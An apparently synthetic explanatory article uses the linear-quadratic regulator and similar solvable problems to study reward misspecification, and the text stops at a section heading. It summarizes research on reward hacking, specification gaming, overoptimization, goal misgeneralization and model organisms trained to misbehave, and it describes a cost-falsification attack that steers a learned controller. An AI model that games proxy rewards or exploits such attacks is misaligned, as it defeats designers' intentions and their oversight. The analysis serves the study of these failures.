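# Linear-quadratic and other solvable control problems as testbeds for reward misspecification and oversight

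## Linear-quadratic control and the failures it is used to study

AI alignment is the effort to make machines pursue what their designers and users want. Most of what researchers know about how alignment fails comes from experiments on trained systems, where nobody can fully write down the true objective or say what the best possible behaviour would have been. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system over time, has a few problems that can be solved by hand. The best known is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the task is to hold a system near a target at the least total cost, when the system responds linearly to its controls and the cost grows with the square of the error and of the effort. Engineers can compute the best controller exactly. They can also compute how badly a controller does when it is given the wrong cost to minimize, so they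 can derive some alignment failures instead of waiting to observe them. It is less clear whether researchers can learn anything about large neural networks from these derivations, since a setting this small leaves out most of a modern AI system.

### A regulator with one state

Picture a pole balanced on a moving cart, and let the number x, the *state*, stand for how far the pole leans. (A real pole needs more than one number, but one is enough for the algebra.) At each step the controller pushes the cart by an amount u, the *action*. The *dynamics* are the rule for the next state:

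x' = ax + bu

Here a describes how the lean changes when nobody intervenes, and b describes how strongly a push changes it. If a is greater than 1, any lean grows by itself. Each step has a cost of qx² + ru², where q and r are positive weights on error and effort, and the total cost is the sum over all future steps. A *policy* is a rule that turns the state into an action, and the task is to find the one with the lowest total cost.

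Call that least total V(x). Doubling the starting lean and every push multiplies every cost by four, so V(x) must have the form px² for some number p. The best total from x is the cost of the current step plus the best total from wherever that step leads:

px² = the minimum over u of [ qx² + ru² + p(ax + bu)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives ru + bp(ax + bu) = 0, and hence

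u = −Kx, with K = abp/(r + b²p)

The number K is the *gain*, and it is the whole policy. Putting this action back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves the scalar *Riccati equation*:

p = q + a²pr/(r + b²p)

Multiplied out, this is a quadratic in p whose two roots have opposite signs. The positive one is the answer.

If a = 1.2 and b = q = r = 1, the quadratic is p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0, so p is about 1.95 and K is about 0.79. Without control, a lean of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73. With the optimal gain, each step multiplies the lean by a − bK, about 0.41, so a lean of 1 shrinks to 0.41, then 0.17, then 0.07.

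For the study of wrong objectives, the cost of gains that are *not* optimal matters just as much. Under any policy u = −Kx, each step multiplies the state by a − bK, so the costs form a geometric series. Starting from x = 1, the total is

J(K) = (q + rK²)/(1 − (a − bK)²)

as long as a − bK lies between −1 and 1. Engineers call such a gain stabilizing. Outside that range the lean never dies away and the total is infinite. For the example system the formula gives:

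| Gain K | Factor a − bK | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.45 |
| 0.79 (optimal) | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.08 |
| 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.44 |
| 2.00 | −0.80 | 13.89 |

A gain of 1.00 is a quarter above the optimum and raises the cost by only about 7%. The cost rises without limit as the gain approaches 0.2 or 2.2, the edges of the stabilizing range.

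With many state variables, x and u become vectors and a, b, q and r become matrices A, B, Q and R. The step cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the raised T marks a transpose, and the formulas keep their shape:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives them in this form and picks out the solution for which every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below 1, the matrix version of the stability condition. The blog post *Linear Policies are Optimal (for simple dynamics and costs)* (2024) derives them by the same steps but writes u = Kx, with the minus sign included in K. In the matrix version of the cost formula, the total cost from x under a stabilizing gain K is xᵀP_K x, where P_K solves the Lyapunov equation P_K = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP_K(A − BK). *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model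 Misspecification* (2024) uses that equation to score arbitrary controllers.

### Noise, and a controller that cannot see clearly

Recht points out that random gusts pushing the pole add a constant to the cost but leave the best actions unchanged. The scalar formula for J(K) is still useful, since multiplying J(K) by the variance of the gusts gives the long-run average cost per step.

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem (LQG), the controller observes the state x only through a reading equal to x plus Gaussian (bell-curve) error. The optimal controller estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*. At each step the filter predicts the state from the dynamics, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The fraction it moves is s/(s + σ²), where s is the variance of the prediction's error and σ² is the variance of the reading's error, so it moves further when the sensor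 is more accurate. In the example system, with gusts and reading errors both of variance 1, s satisfies the same equation as p did, so s is about 1.95 and the filter moves about 66% of the way to each reading. The controller then applies the same gain K as before, treating the estimate as the true state. Designing the filter and the gain separately still gives the optimal controller, a result known as the separation principle.

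### Names for the failures

So far we have assumed that q and r express what the designer wants. Recht observes that engineers are usually given the dynamics but choose the cost function themselves, refining it until the controller meets its specifications, a process he calls something of an art form. The weights in a working controller are thus often stand-ins for what the designer wants. The *true cost* is what the designer cares about, and the *proxy cost* is what the controller minimizes. We mark proxy quantities with a hat, so a designer whose true weights are q and r may specify q̂ and r̂ instead. Machine learning researchers more often maximize a reward, which is minus a cost. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) begins with the standard warning about proxies, the story of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result.

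*Reward hacking* means doing better on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. *Specification gaming* describes the same behaviour as exploiting the letter of an instruction. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from simulated traffic, in which cars merge onto a highway and both the proxy and the true reward seem to favour a fast flow. Smaller neural networks let the merging car in, but larger ones exploited the proxy by making the merging car stop.

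Writers differ on how strictly they define reward hacking. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the term to any high reward that a system gains by exploiting a misspecification. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires the behaviour to degrade or bypass the intended objective. This stricter sense suits a setting where the proxy and true costs can be compared. Joar Skalse and colleagues formalised it in 2022, defining a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy improves the proxy reward while making the true reward worse.

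*Overoptimization* is the stage at which further optimization of the proxy lowers true performance, often after a period in which both improved. Ngo and colleagues give the example of language models trained on human feedback, which often produce text that the learned reward function scores very highly but human raters score badly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run that rewarded desirable habits and correct answers separately. At step 1302, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

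*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions, after training on a correct objective. Suppose a model is trained to check users' answers to arithmetic problems, and every answer in the training data is right. Checking the working and agreeing with the user then score equally well. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models on data of this kind and then tested them on false claims, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). They classify the resulting agreement as sycophancy, but it has the structure of a misgeneralized goal because nothing in the training data was wrong.

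The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) sorts most failures under reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. Control problems are also relevant to how machines learn from people and how people oversee them. A machine that infers people's preferences from their behavior can get them wrong. For example, a driver may brake early out of fear of a collision or only to keep the ride smooth, and the braking looks the same in both cases. The *overseer*, the person or mechanism that measures, rewards, corrects or stops the controller, can also fail. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical evaluator who prefers short answers and knows no Spanish, and who therefore rewards a translation that is brief and wrong. Even a capable overseer is no help if the machine seldom asks, as when an email assistant is so confident in its draft that it sends the message without checking.

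### Model organisms and problems with known answers

In AI research, a *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a specific way so that they can study the failure and test remedies. Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the term from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies partly because they cannot experiment freely on people. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, made 108 model organisms from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters because in naturally occurring cases of misbehavior the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control.

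Building the fault in reduces both difficulties but does not remove them. The makers know which behaviour they tried to instil, but they don't know everything else the training did or what objective, if any, the finished network pursues. Africa and Mani had to exclude runs in which the training failed to produce the intended misbehaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results (conclusions about a network's inner workings) depend strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to train the organism.

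In a solvable control problem, someone specifies the true objective with a few numbers. From these one can compute the exact optimum and how far any other policy falls short of it, which makes it possible to trace the cause of the shortfall. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises in reinforcement learning, demonstrates this in a problem small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The exercise changes the reward for falling into a pit to +5 or +20, and in both cases the trained agent heads for the pit. The exact solution shows, however, that pit-seeking becomes optimal only when that reward reaches 7.774. At +20 the agent had correctly optimised a bad objective, and all ten training runs arrived at the same pit-seeking policy as the exact solution. At +5 the written reward still favoured the intended behaviour, and the agent went to the pit because it had learned too little.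 *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, an error that would have been hard to catch without the exact optimum.

Exact solutions can also show how small an error in the reward is enough to cause failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a problem with three states: a common state, an instrumental goal that serves as a stepping stone, and a terminal goal that gives a large reward M but then returns the agent to the common state for a very long time. The proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. The policy that maximizes this proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever.

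Hubinger and colleagues place model organisms on a spectrum from existence proofs, which show only that a behaviour is possible, to realistic settings, which give evidence of how likely it is to arise when developers are trying to prevent it. LQR results belong at the existence-proof end. They can establish that a mechanism produces a failure and how the damage depends on a, b, q and r, but not how often the mechanism operates in a language model. They are more directly useful as evidence against proposed remedies because, as Recht argues for control methods generally, a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

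### Where the results come from

No published work appears to propose LQR as a testbed for alignment failures. The formulas for gains, costs and filters are standard control theory, and economics contributes a theory of what happens when an employer pays for what is measurable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces reward hacking to two results in economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the easily measured ones, and Baker proved in 1992 that pay tied to an imperfect measure systematically distorts effort.

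Machine learning researchers have long used LQR as a benchmark, usually with unknown dynamics. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) assume the cost is correct and bound the extra cost of a controller that has to learn A and B from limited data. They wanted a baseline because, without one, researchers may struggle to tell a poor algorithm from a software bug or a mechanical flaw. In reward misspecification, the dynamics are known and the cost is wrong.

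The closest work is probably *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which uses a linear-quadratic setting for its examples partly because it gives linear responses and simple closed forms. Their AI acts only once, however, so errors cannot build up over time. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment, but uses LQR and the Kalman filter as tools for steering a network's weights and outputs. *LQPR*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, likewise uses a linear-quadratic method to prove bounds on how a learning agent will behave.

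Simple arithmetic can fill some of the gaps between these literatures. The figures for the system with a = 1.2 were calculated directly from textbook formulas, not taken from a paper, and anyone can repeat the calculations with a pocket calculator.

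## What happens when the controller minimizes the wrong cost

Suppose the designer's true weights are q and r, but the controller receives proxy weights q̂ and r̂. It solves the Riccati equation exactly for these weights and gets a gain K̂ instead of K*, the gain the designer wanted. The gain is the whole policy, so the designer's loss depends only on K̂. Multiplying both proxy weights by the same factor leaves K̂ unchanged, so we can hold r̂ at 1 and vary only q̂.

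### The price of a wrong gain

The formula for J(K) already gives the true cost of any gain, but rearranging it shows how the loss grows with the error. Let p be the optimal cost coefficient under the true weights. The quantity that the controller minimizes at each step is quadratic in u, with its lowest value px² at u = −K*x. So for every action u,

qx² + ru² + p(ax + bu)² = px² + (r + b²p)(u + K*x)²

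The last term is the penalty for departing from the best action at that step. A controller that plays u = −K̂x pays (r + b²p)(K̂ − K*)²x² each time. When we add the equation up over all steps, the term p(ax + bu)² from one step cancels the term px² from the next, and only the starting cost and the penalties remain. From x = 1, the squared states sum to 1/(1 − (a − bK̂)²). The excess cost of a stabilizing gain is therefore

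J(K̂) − J(K*) = (r + b²p)(K̂ − K*)²/(1 − (a − bK̂)²)

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) give the matrix version in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* and credit it to Mania, Tu and Recht (2019). With random gusts, the excess cost per step is the trace of Σ(K̂ − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(K̂ − K*), where Σ is the long-run covariance of the state under the wrong gain K̂. Vignola and colleagues study controllers that are mistaken about the dynamics, but the formula holds regardless of why the gain is wrong.

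The error in the gain is squared in the formula, so small errors add very little cost. In the example system (a = 1.2, b = q = r = 1), an error of 0.04 in either direction adds less than 0.006 to a cost of 1.95. An error ten times as large adds 0.47 if the gain is too high and 1.35 if it is too low. The denominator accounts for this difference. When the gain is too low, the state returns to zero more slowly, so the error adds cost over more steps.

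In LQR, a small error in the weights adds little to the true cost, because the best gain changes continuously with the weights and the true cost is flat around its minimum. Small errors can do more harm in other decision problems. In the three-state problem of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent chooses among a few distinct courses of action, and a slight change in reward can make it switch from one to another.

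### A small weight and a missing one

Now let the proxy understate how much the designer cares about the lean. These figures come directly from the formulas:

| Proxy state weight q̂ | Gain K̂ | True cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 (the true weight) | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 3.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 3.68 |
| approaching 0 | 0.37 | 3.71 |
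| exactly 0 | 0 | infinite |

Setting the weight wrong by a factor of two raises the true cost by 2.5%, and setting it wrong by a factor of a thousand less than doubles it. If the weight is exactly zero, the best policy under the proxy is to do nothing, so the pole falls and the true cost grows without limit while the proxy cost stays at zero.

The jump occurs at q̂ = 0 because the lean then no longer adds to the proxy cost, so minimizing that cost doesn't require stabilizing the pole. For any positive q̂, however small, a lean that grows for ever has an infinite proxy cost, so the controller has to stabilize the pole. When q̂ is tiny, it does so with close to the least control effort possible. The stabilizing gain that needs the least effort is (a² − 1)/(ab), about 0.37 here. It divides the lean by 1.2 at each step, whereas without control the lean would be multiplied by 1.2.

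Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, works through this case with the dynamics x' = γx + u, where γ is greater than 1, and a cost of u² alone. The Riccati equation then has two nonnegative solutions. One is p = 0, which corresponds to applying no control and is the true optimum of the stated problem. The other is p = γ² − 1, which gives the lowest cost that any stable linear controller can achieve. For γ = 1.2 it equals 0.44, the value that p̂ approaches in the table as the weight shrinks.

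The solution an engineer gets can depend on the algorithm. A common way to solve the Riccati equation is to guess a value of p, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Bertsekas shows that this procedure converges to γ² − 1 from any positive guess but stays at zero if it starts there. Policy iteration, which improves an existing controller step by step, also finds the stable solution if the first controller is stable. An engineer could therefore leave the state out of the cost, get a sensible controller from the software, and never notice that the objective is wrong. A more thorough optimizer would find the policy of doing nothing, which has a lower proxy cost.

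Leaving out the *effort* term does much less damage. With r̂ = 0, the controller uses a gain of 1.2 to cancel the whole lean in one step, and the true cost is 2.44, about 25% above the optimum. Engineers sometimes choose such a cost on purpose and call the method minimum variance control, which is the main application Vignola and colleagues consider.

### What the cost has to see

Control theorists call the missing condition *detectability*. Bertsekas's version requires the whole state to shrink to zero whenever the actions and the penalized part of the state both do. If some linear controller can also stabilize the system, detectability guarantees that the Riccati equation has only one solution without negative costs, and that the resulting controller is stable. Detectability fails if the cost penalizes only effort and a is above 1.

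Detectability allows the designer to leave some motions out of the cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics (2026)* explains that an optimizer has no reason to suppress a motion that adds nothing to the cost, but that the omission does not harm stability if the motion dies away unaided. Suppose a pole has a = 0.8, so that it rights itself. With the state left out of the cost, the controller again does nothing. The true total from x = 1 is then 2.78, which is finite but about double the 1.37 that the best controller would have achieved.

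A cost can include every state variable and still fail to penalize instability. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) describes an unstable system with two states in which the cost depends only on their sum. From certain starting points, with zero input, the two states grow without limit in opposite directions and their sum stays at zero. The cost also stays at zero, so zero input is optimal. A designer who checked only that each variable appeared in the cost would miss this fault.

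Numerical methods can also return a controller that minimizes the cost but does not stabilize the system. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) tests several design methods on a system with one unpenalized state that neither grows nor decays on its own. The standard method does not apply because the Riccati equation has no stabilizing solution. One alternative returned an optimal but non-stabilizing controller in 8 of 100 trials from random starting points.

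### When the task ends

The reassuring figure of 3.71 assumes that the controller plans for an endless future. Real tasks end, and a controller with a fixed number of steps left can work out its gain by running the Riccati equation backwards from the end. With no cost attached to the final state, this starts from p₀ = 0 and continues

p₍ₙ₊₁₎ = q̂ + a²pₙ/(1 + pₙ)

With n steps remaining, the gain is apₙ₋₁/(1 + pₙ₋₁). For a proxy weight of one millionth, direct calculation gives:

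| Steps remaining | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00007 |
| 20 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.08 |
| 33 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.37 |

The gain is half its long-run value when about 33 steps remain. The controller stabilizes the pole when many more steps than that remain, but hardly acts when far fewer do, because the lean will not have time to grow large enough to add much to the proxy cost. In a task that lasts only 20 steps, a lean of 1 grows to about 38 and the true cost exceeds 3,000, although the right controller would have kept it below 2. The proxy cost is about 0.003. In a task of 100 steps, the controller that minimizes the proxy cost stabilizes the pole for most of the task and stops stabilizing it near the end.

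Each tenfold cut in the proxy weight lengthens the idle stretch by a little over six steps. In the limit of zero weight, the idle stretch lasts the whole task, however long the task is. A small weight and a zero weight therefore lead to completely different behaviour over an infinite horizon, but they can be practically the same over a short task.

### Tampering with the cost

The weights can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, study an attacker who falsifies the data from which a controller learns its cost. They prove that, for small changes in the weights, the learned gain changes by at most a constant times the change in the state weights plus another constant times the change in the effort weights. Both constants grow as the controlled system gets closer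 to instability.

The proof assumes *observability*, a stronger condition than detectability under which every motion of the state shows up in the cost. It therefore excludes the missing-weight case, where no such bound could hold. The printed constants also require effort weights above 1, so they can't be applied to the example system. For that system, by direct calculation, cutting the state weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the gain from 0.794 to 0.776 and raises the true cost by less than 0.1%.

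An attacker also cannot produce every gain. Huang and Zhu note that no positive weights make a destabilizing gain optimal, and that even some stabilizing gains are not optimal for any permitted cost. In the example system, positive weights produce only gains between 0.37 and 1.2, so an attacker who could set q̂ and r̂ to any positive values could raise the true long-run cost to at most 3.71.

Huang and Zhu simulate an attack that sends a vehicle to a dangerous place. The vehicle moves in three dimensions and should come to rest at the origin. The learner estimates the cost from 400 recorded steps, and the attacker changes the recorded costs by 2.296% overall. The learner finds the same gain as it would from clean data but adds a constant push to its actions. That push carries the vehicle to the point (1, 0, −1) and holds it there.

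This attack works because Huang and Zhu's cost function allows a term linear in the state, which a pure LQR cost lacks. Adding −2qcx to qx² gives q(x − c)² minus a constant, so the controller steers towards c instead of zero, as competently as before. The attack is less subtle than the 2.296% figure suggests. The smallest direct change to the cost parameters that Huang and Zhu found would produce the same policy had a combined size of 1.81, while the true weights were only 1 for the state and 0.5 for effort. A learner that compared its estimated parameters with the values it expected might well notice a change that large, even if nobody could see it in the raw costs.

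### Can a proxy be safe to optimize?

The excess-cost formula measures the harm from one particular wrong gain. A designer might hope for more, namely an unhackable proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when such proxies exist. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected total rewards of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

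J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and *unhackable* if it contains no such pair.

Their opening example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

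The robot has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they visit, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. If the agent can instead choose any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant.

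The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. If policies are points in a space of visit frequencies, each reward function divides that space into parallel layers of equal value. If the layers of two reward functions are not parallel to each other, they cross, and near any crossing there is a direction in which one reward rises and the other falls. The same argument applies to any set of policies that includes a small open region of this space, including the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

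The theorem does not cover LQR. It concerns problems with finitely many states and actions, and the linear gains form only a curve within a much larger set of policies. A direct argument gives the same conclusion for the scalar regulator, however. The cost J(K) is infinite at both edges of the stabilizing range and has a single turning point between them, so it falls until the gain reaches its best value and rises afterwards. If two costs have different best gains, any increase in K between those gains lowers one cost and raises the other, so the two costs rank any two gains in that interval in opposite order.

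For instance, a proxy cost with q̂ = 0.1 is lowest at a gain of 0.49, while the true cost is lowest at 0.79. Moving from 0.79 to 0.49 lowers the proxy cost from 0.87 to 0.69 but raises the true cost from 1.95 to 2.51. A controller that starts at a higher gain lowers both costs until it reaches 0.79. Two scalar costs with positive weights are therefore unhackable only if the same gain minimizes both, which means they have the same ratio of weights and rank all gains identically.

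By this standard, a proxy with q̂ = 0.9 is hackable, even though optimizing it fully raises the designer's cost by less than 0.1%. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest counting a disagreement only when the true rewards differ by more than some margin. In LQR, the excess-cost formula gives the information needed to set that margin.

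Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) later defined reward hacking relative to a reference policy, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The definition assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy earned. If the reference gain is 1.00, with a true cost of 2.08, then optimizing the proxy with q̂ = 0.5 is not hacking, because it lowers the true cost to 2.00, but optimizing it with q̂ = 0.1 is hacking, because it raises the true cost above 2.08.

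This definition is closer to what a designer worries about, but LQR shows a weakness in using correlation as a safety check. Under a fixed gain K, every action is −Kx, so the true cost of a step is (q + rK²)x² and its proxy cost is (q̂ + r̂K²)x². The two are proportional, so their correlation is exactly 1 for any proxy weights. On data from any controller with a nonzero gain, even the proxy that omits the state correlates perfectly with the true cost, though its best policy lets the pole fall. Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst reward function consistent with the correlation. Their guarantee holds only for policies that stay within the states and actions visited by the reference policy, and a policy with a different gain leaves that set.

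### Omission when resources are limited

The regulator whose cost omits the pole lets it fall because nothing in that cost penalizes the fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a setting where an optimizer can actively harm what its designer left out of the objective, rather than just neglect it, by taking resources from it.

One model describes the world by L attributes, all of which a human values. The human's utility is continuous and increases with each attribute. Limited resources restrict which combinations of attributes are feasible, and raising any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise this proxy, which eventually reaches or approaches its highest possible value.

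Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. They point out that the overall outcome need not be bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome must be bad. It considers all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least some given utility, ignoring the floors. This set must be *compact* (closed and bounded) for every utility level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any incomplete proxy and any utility level, optimization ends below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is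 low enough. If compactness fails, there is an incomplete proxy for which this guarantee does not hold. Compactness holds, for example, if utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Optimizing only the first two raises utility at first, but the gain soon levels off and then reverses. If the minimum for each quantity is zero, revenue and engagement end up at about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total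 of 14.1. Sharing the resources equally would give 5 of each and a total of 20.

In LQR, the harm from leaving a state out of the cost depends on whether that state would grow without bound if left uncontrolled. In the resource model, it depends on whether running down the omitted attribute frees something the robot can use, so even an attribute that would be safe if left alone can be at risk. The floor on the attribute limits the harm, much as natural stability does in LQR.

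In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for identifying harmful proxies, partly because it is too weak: the floors may prevent any harm. Suppose there are two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Compactness holds, and the robot ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. The human is worse off if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but better off if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is still correct, because they state that the floor must be low enough, but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular proxy is harmful without knowing how low the floors are.

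Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, since it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states and the robot's behavior unchanged. The robot still sacrifices y, and the human still ends up worse off when starting from (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds. This objection is convincing because a condition meant to explain why a proxy fails should not depend on whether the utilities we assign to very bad outcomes have a lower limit.

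Neth offers two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy never reaches a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in the current state, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. If it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the human worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). These conditions are easier to interpret than compactness, although checking Actual Balance still requires some knowledge of the true utility function.

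Both papers consider remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, improving a suitable proxy also improves true utility. They also let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. Under further assumptions about the shape of utility and the constraint, this process converges on the best state if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most and the least utility per unit of resource and the robot holds the rest constant. Neth replies that this requires the human to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that the difficulty of doing so was the reason for using a proxy. Neth finds a more modest policy plausible, in which the human stops the optimizer on noticing that things are getting worse overall.

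## How true performance changes as optimization of a proxy increases

The excess-cost formula gives the designer's loss once the controller has fully minimized the proxy. Most optimizers, however, reduce the proxy gradually and can be stopped early. In many cases the true cost falls at first and then rises, and in LQR the whole curve can be computed.

### The regulator's curve

Take a system that settles by itself, with a = 0.9 and b = q = 1, in which effort is expensive: the true effort weight is r = 10. The proxy has r̂ = 0.01, which treats effort as almost free. The controller starts at K = 0 and follows gradient descent on the proxy cost, repeatedly nudging the gain in whichever direction lowers that cost. The formula for J(K) gives both costs at each gain it passes through:

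| Gain K | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.06 |
| 0.19 (true optimum) | 2.00 | 2.74 |
| 0.40 | 1.34 | 3.47 |
| 0.62 | 1.09 | 5.26 |
| 0.89 (proxy optimum) | 1.01 | 8.94 |

The proxy cost and the true cost both fall until the gain reaches 0.19. Beyond that, a higher gain still shrinks the state faster, but the extra control effort adds more to the true cost than the smaller errors remove. At a gain of 0.62, the true cost is back to its value with no control, and at the proxy optimum it is 70% above that value.

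With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent reaches the best gain after about 15 steps and returns to its starting true cost after about 300. A faster algorithm can skip this period of improvement. Policy iteration moves the gain from 0 to 0.90 in one step, which raises the true cost from 5.26 to 9.07.

The proxy cost does not show where the turning point is. If the true effort weight were 1 instead of 10, gradient descent would pass through the same gains and proxy costs, but the best gain to stop at would be 0.54.

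### One step with Gaussian choices

Gains are a poor unit for comparing the amount of optimization in a regulator and a language model. Machine learning researchers usually measure it by the *KL divergence* of the optimized distribution p from the starting distribution q, which is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if p and q are the same and grows as the optimizer makes rare outcomes common.

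A one-step problem gives an exact curve in these units. A system initially draws a vector x from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is w·x, and the true reward is v·x − (c/2)|x|². The proxy's vector w points in a somewhat different direction from v, and the proxy omits the penalty on large |x|.

Among all distributions at a given KL divergence from the start, the one with the highest proxy reward is the starting density multiplied by e^(ηw·x) and rescaled, where η measures the optimization pressure. Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian with the same spread, now centred on ηw. Its KL divergence is half the squared length of that centre. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the centre has moved a distance √2·d in the direction of w, and

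proxy gain = √2|w|d

true gain = √2|v|cos(θ)d − cd²

where θ is the angle between v and w. The proxy gain is a straight line in d, while the true gain is a parabola that rises and then falls.

For |v| = 1, cos θ = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the true gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 18 nats and returns to zero at 72 nats. If the proxy pointed along v, the gain would peak at 5, at 50 nats. The optimizer would still overshoot this peak because the proxy would lack the penalty.

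A more general identity predicts where the turn comes. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove it for any starting distribution, any proxy reward Ĵ and any true reward J. When the optimizer reweights outcomes by e^(ηĴ),

rate of change of the average of J with η = covariance of J and Ĵ

with the covariance taken under the *current*, already optimized distribution. The proof takes one line. As η grows, each outcome gains weight at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the average proxy reward, so the average of J changes by the average of J times that difference, which is the covariance. The true reward thus rises exactly as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the outcomes the optimizer now produces.

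In the Gaussian example this covariance is |w|(|v|cos θ − √2·cd), which reaches zero at 18 nats, as expected. At the start, where d = 0, it is |v||w|cos θ for any c. Measuring it on the starting distribution therefore shows how fast the true reward rises at first, but not when it will start to fall.

### The curves that researchers fitted to language models

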